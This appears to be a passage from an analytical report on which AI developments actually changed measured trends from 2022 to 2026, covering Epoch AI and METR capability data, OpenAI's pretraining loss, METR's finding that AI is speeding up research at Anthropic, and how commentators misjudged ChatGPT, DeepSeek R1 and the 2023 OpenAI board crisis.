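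The consequences for security are much more diffuse, because they depend on thousands of maintainers and on attackers who often exploit a flaw long after it becomes public. Eight months of data cannot show how many of the flaws found in 2026 will eventually lead to attacks. It is also too soon to know whether early government access will become settled practice, since Biden's order looked settled after six months but did not last. By October, Anthropic was widening access by offering its strongest models with fewer restrictions to qualified security professionals.

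It is also unclear how much later the same events would have happened without Mythos. On Epoch AI's trend, an ordinary model would have reached Mythos Preview's level at writing exploits around November 2026, with a full interval of July 2026 to May 2027. Another lab would then have faced the same decision about release, and the government would have had much the same reasons to step in. In that case, Mythos brought the executive order forward by perhaps half a year. The export controls are harder to predict because they depended so much on the bad relationship between one company and one administration.

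## AI advances that changed the trend without being hailed

Another way to look for turning points is to find when measured progress sped up and work back to the cause. Two speed-ups stand out, and neither began with an event that most people had heard of. AI models began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2026 the rate at which OpenAI's models got better at predicting text rose severalfold.

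### The speed-up of 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, a 90% speed-up.

ChatGPT and R1 did not set records on this index. OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, which is listed in the index under March 2022. R1 scored about 140 in January 2025, three points below OpenAI's o1 a month earlier.

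METR tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can do. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months and mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, based on only six data points. Later data for models released in 2024 and 2025 confirmed the speed-up, with the horizon doubling about every three and a half months. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and estimates the speed-up at 40%. The estimates differ presumably because Epoch AI compared different periods.

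The doubling time changes little when outsiders reanalyse the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models made most of that easier progress before October 2024, so correcting for it should make the later speed-up look larger.

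A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, as a commenter pointed out on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoided this problem by judging curves on how well they predicted later models. It compared eight curves, including a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Another used two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

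The procedure tests how well each curve, fitted only to past data, predicts later data. For the Epoch index, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured its errors over the following six months. It then added one more data point, fitted the curves again and repeated these steps until the data ran out. It chose the curve with the smallest average error. Epoch AI also left out data points one at a time to see whether the ranking changed.

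The two separate lines predicted best on the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Some of the smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not determine the exact rate.

A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Labs had not trained their models for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most breaks.

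The speed-up may also be confined to work that a computer can check. Labs train reasoning models on mathematics and programming because software can mark the answers, and the three measures that sped up consist largely of such tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's collection in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). For one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

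### A break five months before its supposed cause

OpenAI released the first public reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, but Epoch AI's first estimate puts the break in April. The Epoch AI scores below help explain the gap.

| Release | Model | Score | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | No |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | No |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | No |
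| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | Yes |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | No |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | Yes |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | Yes |

The estimated break comes early partly because a bent line cannot jump. Suppose an index grows by 8 points a year until September 2024, jumps by 3 points, and then grows by 14 a year. A bent line has to steepen before September to fit the later points. Extended backwards, the new trend line meets the old one in March 2024, half a year before the change. The actual index did jump with o1-mini, so a fit of this kind will date the break too early.

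However, models without reasoning also improved faster in 2024. Their best score rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release, then by 11 points in the year to February 2025. The early scores have wide margins of error, so the small gain in the first year may be partly noise. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming for its time, and some people suspected that Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning on checkable problems, without the long written reasoning that came later. Epoch AI acknowledges that several changes arrived within a few months of each other, including more reinforcement learning and more computing power used to answer each question.

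If reinforcement learning was the main cause, the change had no single date. Several labs adopted the method gradually, and o1 was the first product to make it obvious. Its release led competitors to release their own reasoning models somewhat sooner, but the method would probably have spread without it.

The faster pace has lasted so far. The record rose by 12.4 points in the year after o1 and by another 7.4 in the following six months. A comment quoted in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that the speed-up might be a one-time effect, and that progress would return to its old rate once labs had raised their spending on reinforcement learning from almost nothing to the level of their spending on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

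### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model reads the first three words and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, its loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. At 10%, the loss would be 2.30. The loss on a whole text is the average over its N tokens:

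loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, and so on. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is another way to express the same quantity, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code that was kept out of their training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the recent model 47%.

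Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend line with one change in slope to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

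The "seven times" figure depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 in about a year, which is half the pace of 2026 but nearly four times the average for 2022 to 2025. Progress then stalled. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models had improved almost entirely through post-training. Pretraining began to advance again with GPT-5.3.

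gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, therefore offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had famously failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company fixed its problems and then applied all its delayed improvements in quick succession, the loss would fall steeply for a while without any permanent change in the rate of discovery. This fits the long stall very well. It also implies that the steep part will end, which a few more models should reveal.

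The measurements could also be misleading. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If Pachocki's figures do not correct for this, they understate progress before 2026, though the change came too early to explain the bend. The sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the curve's shape is an artefact. A model trained on more code would also do better on this sample without necessarily predicting other text better.

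Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a matching break, according to a METR note of 5 December described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Both should have shown one if models' general capabilities had suddenly started improving several times faster. The note suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning, and that using it better can raise test scores while the loss barely changes.

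The speed-up of 2024 happened this way. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, but their pretraining losses were about the same, so the 2024 change wasn't visible in the loss. The change of 2026 wasn't visible in the index.

On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the bend is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat. The two companies used different texts, so the levels are not directly comparable. Still, Anthropic's milder bend suggests that much of OpenAI's was a recovery from its earlier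 trouble.

### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

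Scores on the main measurement, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Different analytical choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in the research, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

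The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. The industry's 2024 speed-up reflected OpenAI's own, because OpenAI held most of the records at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, by a similar factor. Large-scale reinforcement learning, which arrived later at Anthropic, may have caused each company's single speed-up. Nobody attributed the first speed-up to coding agents, which were not yet good enough.

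Epoch AI's data broadly support this timing. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then by 12.5 points in little more than six months. But the later period ends with Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the larger and more expensive Mythos line. Among the Opus models alone, scores rose by about 17 points a year after November 2025, a much smaller speedup.

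dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reached a similar view after redrawing METR's chart. The data fit a jump when Mythos arrived, together with a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but this version includes both.

The public data alone are not enough to attribute most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. METR could still be right about the role of AI. It had seen internal evidence that its critics had not, and two causes could have contributed to the same speed-up.

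The public learned of the speed-up several months late. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the factor just below two in the private version and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

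### Coding agents

A coding agent reads the files in a software project, edits them, runs the program, checks the errors and tries again until it completes the task or gives up. Anthropic introduced Claude Code as a limited research preview in February 2025, alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and made it generally available in May. OpenAI previewed its Codex agent that month and opened it to general use in October. Anthropic said that by November Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

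Programmers who used these tools remember a later date. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in January that the models of the previous November seemed to have crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many harder programming problems could be solved. He named Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, though GPT-5.2 came out in December. By August his website had a label for posts about the November inflection, which now lists GPT-5.1 in place of GPT-5.2, so he seems to remember the turning point more firmly than its date.

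Opus 4.5 was an ordinary improvement on the Epoch index. It scored three points more than Anthropic's best model of two months earlier and three points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the week before. But a small improvement can make a large difference to an agent, because its errors accumulate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks. At 99.5% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Someone who needs a tool to work most of the time will therefore notice a sudden change even if the index rises at its usual pace.

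The evidence that coding agents changed a trend is weaker than the evidence for reasoning models. No published measure of AI capabilities shows a change in trend at the launch of Claude Code or Codex, and revenue figures show that companies were paying for the tools but not how much more software they produced. The best evidence of a wider effect is METR's guess about Anthropic, since coding agents are one of the main ways AI helps researchers there. If the guess is right, a tool released as a side product in February 2025 may have been speeding up AI development within about a year, though most of that effect has yet to appear if nostalgebraist is right.

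### How much notice each advance got

ChatGPT and R1 both reached the general public within about a week of release. In the Bluesky study of academic and AI communities, no other model family matched DeepSeek's peak, even though the study ran until August 2026 and covered the spread of coding agents and the months when OpenAI's loss was falling fastest.

Nobody seems to have published comparable counts for o1 or for the launch of the first coding agents, so the contrast with them is partly an impression. It is plausible because o1-preview was available only to paying customers and hid its reasoning, so many people first watched a model reason when they tried R1 four months later. R1 therefore got much of the attention for a change that had begun before it.

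The change in pretraining could not attract attention for most of 2026 because outsiders did not have the data. Pachocki's post came nine months after the estimated break, and specialists reacted at once. Sam Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. METR's finding on Anthropic reached general readers even faster, through an Associated Press report that Scripps News carried the same day under the title *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In both cases, the speed-up had already been under way for months.

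### Chosen with hindsight?

Someone who searches the data for breaks and then looks for causes will always find some neglected advance nearby, because AI labs release products and publish methods every week. Most of the ones that get little attention don't deserve more. The examples here are therefore not evidence of how often an obscure advance turns out to matter, but they do show that one of the largest measured changes in AI since 2022 did not begin with any of the events that the public treated as decisive.

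Epoch AI's forecasting test reduces the problem for reasoning models but does not remove it. Each curve had to predict later data, and anyone could have told a reasoning model from an ordinary one on the day it was released. But Epoch AI chose to separate the two groups in 2026, when it already knew that the distinction mattered. A forecaster in September 2024 would have had two reasoning models and no way to estimate how fast their successors would improve.

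Some people did hail these advances. François Chollet, who designed a well-known test of abstract reasoning, described o3's result on it in December 2024 as a step change in what AI could do. Willison noticed the improvement in coding agents within about two months, and Brockman publicly praised OpenAI's new pretrained model around the time the loss began to fall. "Unhailed" here means that few people outside the field paid attention, which was true of reasoning models only until R1.

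A fairer test would start with the attention AI releases received instead of with breaks in the trend. Someone could list every notable release of a given year, rank them by searches or news stories in the first month, and check two years later which ones coincided with a lasting change. Such a study would have very little data, since only two or three breaks have been measured since 2022, and its list might miss the gradual spread of reinforcement learning.

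## What participants recognised at the time and what they got wrong

The committee members in *AI 2027* know roughly what is at stake when they vote on Agent-4. People in the real events often didn't know what was at stake, or misjudged it. OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT, analysts wrote OpenAI off a day before Sam Altman returned, and investors sold Nvidia shares just before the company's sales boomed.

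The best evidence of what participants recognised at the time is what they said or did before they knew the outcome, because afterwards some remember having seen it coming and others like to say how little they suspected.

### What OpenAI expected from ChatGPT

The day before ChatGPT launched, Greg Brockman told staff to expect "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a *New York Times* story summarised in Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). Some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023), and ChatGPT reached one million users in five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch.

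Both stories appeared about a year later, by which time OpenAI's staff had put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers. A successful company has some reason to exaggerate its surprise, but OpenAI's preparations support the stories. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that the login system became a bottleneck and that ChatGPT was running on inefficient code, although the research side had something faster. A company that expected a million users in a week would presumably have fixed these problems first. Before the release, OpenAI also had to pay its roughly 200 testers to use the chatbot.

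OpenAI's executives shelved ChatGPT in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields, then changed their minds in November when those tools failed to catch on internally, according to a Forbes article quoted by Willison (2025). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, recalled that the executives spent a whole meeting on whether to release it, and that some doubted it was "worth our time" (OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*). Business Insider reported that William Fedus, who worked at OpenAI, pointed out a discouraging precedent, which was that Meta had taken its Galactica chatbot offline shortly before because of its inaccurate answers.

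The executives expected the breakthrough to come from GPT-4. Brockman said they knew from their first conversations with GPT-4 that it would change the world, and that they saw ChatGPT as a way to test their systems before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, looked so bad by comparison that they couldn't imagine anyone wanting it. The public had never used GPT-4 and was comparing ChatGPT with much weaker chatbots, so the executives' knowledge of the better model made them worse at predicting how people would react.

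Two statements from the time fit Brockman's account. On launch day Altman wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think", while calling ChatGPT an early demo. On 31 December Brockman predicted that 2023 would make 2022 look like "a sleepy year for AI advancement & adoption" (Bailey 2023, *Welcoming Our New Chatbot Overlords*). By then ChatGPT was already a hit, and Brockman knew what OpenAI would release next. The executives were right about the direction of AI but misjudged which product would make the public notice.

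Helen Toner's testimony that the board learned of the launch from social media is weaker evidence of low expectations. Daily Journal reported her saying that she was used to the board not being informed about things. Executives who didn't tell directors about other matters might also have failed to tell them about a launch they considered important.

### The quiet weeks before the DeepSeek panic

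DeepSeek V3 attracted some attention in December 2024, but people didn't see it as "a major bombshell", Timothy B. Lee wrote in Understanding AI a month later. Other companies had been releasing open models that were good but not quite the best, and V3 looked like another. Lee had named DeepSeek in May 2024 as one of three Chinese AI companies to watch.

In the Bluesky study, Huynh and colleagues counted users as engaged if they had posted about DeepSeek in the past 24 hours. After R1's release on 20 January, engagement rose slightly in the four groups closest to the technology: AI researchers, people with a general interest in AI, computer scientists and engineers. Engagement in the other groups stayed largely flat until 27 January, when the stock market fell. Almost all the groups with enough data then peaked between 1.3 and 1.6 days after the start of that day.

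The researchers also tried to separate reactions to the news from reactions to other users. In their model, the rate at which someone starts posting about DeepSeek is

rate = β × e + μ

Here e is the number of accounts the person follows that are posting about DeepSeek, β is the influence of each one, and μ is the response to everything outside the network, such as newspapers. They estimated μ on 27 January from users who followed no one posting about DeepSeek at the time, and compared it with its value in a quieter period.

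| Group | Users who posted about DeepSeek, January and February 2025 | Rise in μ on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| General interest in AI | 21.1% | 52-fold |
| AI research | 10.7% | 19-fold |
| Computer science | 9.7% | 78-fold |
| Economics | 5.1% | 342-fold |
| Political science | 4.0% | 110-fold |
| Sociology and anthropology | 2.7% | 505-fold |

The rise was smallest among AI researchers, probably because more of them had already been discussing DeepSeek. Sociologists had hardly mentioned it before the crash.

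In ten of the eleven groups with enough data, the model suggests that discussion at its peak could have kept growing through the follower network alone. Much of the attention may therefore have come from people copying one another rather than judging for themselves that R1 was important. But people who follow each other also tend to read the same news, which can look like copying. The study counted mentions, so a post calling R1 overrated counted as much as one calling it historic. It couldn't measure the reaction to V3's release because its data begin on 1 January 2025.

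Posts about Claude, by contrast, rose in early 2026, before either of the two Claude events that the researchers had marked, and stayed high. Users seem to have decided gradually that Claude mattered, rather than on a single day.

### Predictions that OpenAI was finished

On Monday 20 November 2023, Altman seemed to be joining Microsoft, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to follow him. Anchorage Daily News' *The idea of OpenAI is dead* (2023) quoted several forecasts that day. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* that one could argue Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0". An account on X called it one of the greatest "acquisitions" of all time, according to Fox Business' *Can OpenAI survive the turmoil?*.

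| Who | Forecast or judgement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fred Havemeyer, analyst at Macquarie | OpenAI might re-emerge as a much smaller research organisation | It kept most of its staff and grew enormously |
| Deb Raji, AI researcher at Mozilla | OpenAI would need at least six months to rehire and recover | Altman agreed to return the next night, and the staff stayed |
| Adam Struck, venture capitalist | Microsoft had acquired all of OpenAI's value for almost nothing | Microsoft had invested $13 billion and ended up with 27% of the shares |
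| Ben Thompson | OpenAI was now less likely to join the five biggest technology companies | Its reported valuation was $1.25 trillion by November 2026 |
| Ben Thompson | Anthropic's future as an independent company looked "increasingly tenuous" | Investors valued it at $183 billion in September 2025 |

OpenAI was reportedly valued at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, although it was still losing money, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

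Most of these forecasts were reasonable if Altman went to Microsoft and the staff followed him. The mistake was to treat an announcement as final while people could still change their minds. Fortune (2023) was more careful the same day, noting that those who stood to lose could still hope for the board to be "flipped". Thompson also hedged near the end of his article, conceding that perhaps not much had changed.

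The same commentators were much more accurate about OpenAI's governance than about its prospects. The Anchorage Daily News article concluded that the board probably could not both lead the AI industry and restrain it. "The idea of OpenAI is dead" referred to this arrangement, not to the company. The directors who lost their seats later came to a similar view.

### Chips and the pretraining plateau

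In an analysis that circulated the weekend before the January 2025 crash, Jeffrey Emanuel argued that the industry had been buying far more computing power than it needed and that total demand could fall well short of projections. A commenter on Lee's article thought Nvidia's high share price "was not justified" if a limited number of older chips would be enough.

Demand kept growing. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment that February and listed computing power as one of three things the company needed to serve its customers. Nvidia provided $30 billion of the money, so it was partly financing one of its own customers. Seven months later, Brockman still said a shortage of computing power was holding OpenAI back.

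Claims about pretraining are harder to judge. In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In January 2025, Lee wrote that the trend toward ever-larger models seemed to have "run out of steam in 2024". OpenAI's loss data, published two years after Sutskever's remark, show that both had described the company's recent progress fairly accurately. However, the plateau was temporary, and Anthropic didn't have one.

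Raschka says he argued in 2025 that pretraining was "not plateauing, but it's boring", and he treats OpenAI's data as support for that view. He was right that pretraining could still improve models. The claims about a plateau can't be tested because they didn't say how long it would last.

### Diplomatic cables and false alarms

The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that even a perfectly informed observer could not judge the significance of a recent event, because that significance depends on what happens later. The historian Matthew Connelly, the social scientist Duncan Watts and their colleagues tested this idea on nearly two million US diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979 (covered in Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft*, 2019). Decades later, official historians selected 1,723 of these cables, or 0.09%, for a published record of American foreign policy.

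The researchers scored how important each cable had seemed at the time, using 22 details such as how urgent or secret it was and whether it needed the attention of the president or secretary of state. They then checked whether high-scoring cables were the ones historians chose. They also trained a machine-learning model on the text and other details of the cables from 1973 to 1978, and tested it on those from 1979.

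| Cables from 1979 | Importance at the time | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged, and chosen by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged, but not chosen | 753 | 173 |
| Chosen by historians, but missed | 151 | 141 |

Only about 2% of the cables that seemed most important at the time made it into the historical record, and the diplomats' markings missed 90% of the cables in that record. The model did better but still missed most of them.

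The markings were of some use. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables dealt with the major events of the period, such as the Iranian Revolution. The scores also separated the historic cables well from an equal number of others. They worked less well on the full archive, because it held more than 1,100 ordinary cables for every historic one.

This follows from simple arithmetic. If a fraction p of events are historic, and observers correctly flag a fraction h of those and wrongly flag a fraction f of the rest, then

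share of alarms that are right = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

Very few AI releases change a trend, so even good judges will raise many false alarms. Suppose observers flag 90% of historic events and 5% of ordinary ones. If half of all events are historic, about 95% of their alarms are right. With the same skill, about 49% are right if one event in 20 is historic, and fewer than 2% are right if one in 1,000 is.

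The figures probably understate how well the diplomats judged importance. An "urgent" label means that someone needs a quick answer, whether or not the cable will matter to historians. As the sociologist Emily Erikson told Scientific American, the choice of which cables to print also depended on the subjective judgement of a few historians. They had no reason to print every cable about the same negotiations, and 83 of the model's 173 false alarms were about subjects that also appeared among its correct picks.

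### Why people misjudged the events

Some mistakes came from missing information that, in principle, someone could have published or read. Outsiders who argued about pretraining in 2024 and 2025 had no access to OpenAI's loss data, and most investors hadn't read DeepSeek's report on V3. OpenAI's misjudgement of ChatGPT was different, because nobody knew how the public would respond until people had tried it.

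More information would not have been enough to predict consequences that depended on later decisions. On 20 November 2023, someone who had read every message between Altman and the directors still couldn't have known what they would agree the next night. R1's effect on chip sales depended on whether labs would spend their savings on larger models. If they had cut their budgets instead, Emanuel's prediction would look correct today.

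Later events can also give an old document a meaning it didn't have when it was written. One of the cables the historians chose was part of a review of the State Department's policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and looked like routine administration, and the machine-learning model ranked it second from last among the historic cables. It became important because of what happened to gay rights in the following decades.

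People may also benefit from calling an event historic. Connelly blames "a kind of narcissism of the present", but there are more practical motives too. Analysts and newsletter writers compete for readers, and a dramatic event gives people a chance to promote a view they already hold. Sutskever had recently founded a lab that was looking for an alternative to scaling up pretraining. Thompson had long been sceptical of OpenAI's nonprofit structure, and admitted he was wary of a story that confirmed what he already believed.

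Self-interest can also lead participants to play down an event. Calling ChatGPT a research preview protected OpenAI from the kind of embarrassment Meta had just suffered. People also make mistakes when they have a strong incentive to be right, as the investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 did with their own or their clients' money.

### People who judged well

The day after the crash, Lee correctly predicted that cheaper AI would lead people to use much more of it. He reasoned from 60 years of falling computing costs, during which companies such as Intel and Nvidia had grown rapidly. But in the same article he attributed the crash to a tariff leak, which was probably not the cause.

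Specialists also noticed several of the less publicised advances early, as François Chollet did with o3. They are better at recognising an unusual model than at predicting how companies, voters or investors will respond to it. The same was true of OpenAI's executives in November 2022.

Many of the successful forecasts extended something already under way, as Lee's did, or were so broad that they could hardly fail. Altman's remark about language interfaces, for example, included no deadline or number. Brockman's forecast for 2023 was more specific, but he was helping to make it come true. The forecasts that failed worst in November 2023 were detailed and concerned a situation that was still changing by the hour.

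These examples can't show how often people judge correctly, because journalists preserve the most embarrassing mistakes and forecasters publicise their own successes. To measure that fairly, someone would have to collect every public prediction from the week of each event and score them by the same rules several years later.

Claude Mythos would be a good case for such a count. Of these events, it most resembles the scenes in which characters know they are at a decisive moment, because Anthropic and US officials treated it as one almost from the start. But outsiders disagreed about how new its abilities were, and after eight months it is too early to say who understood it better.
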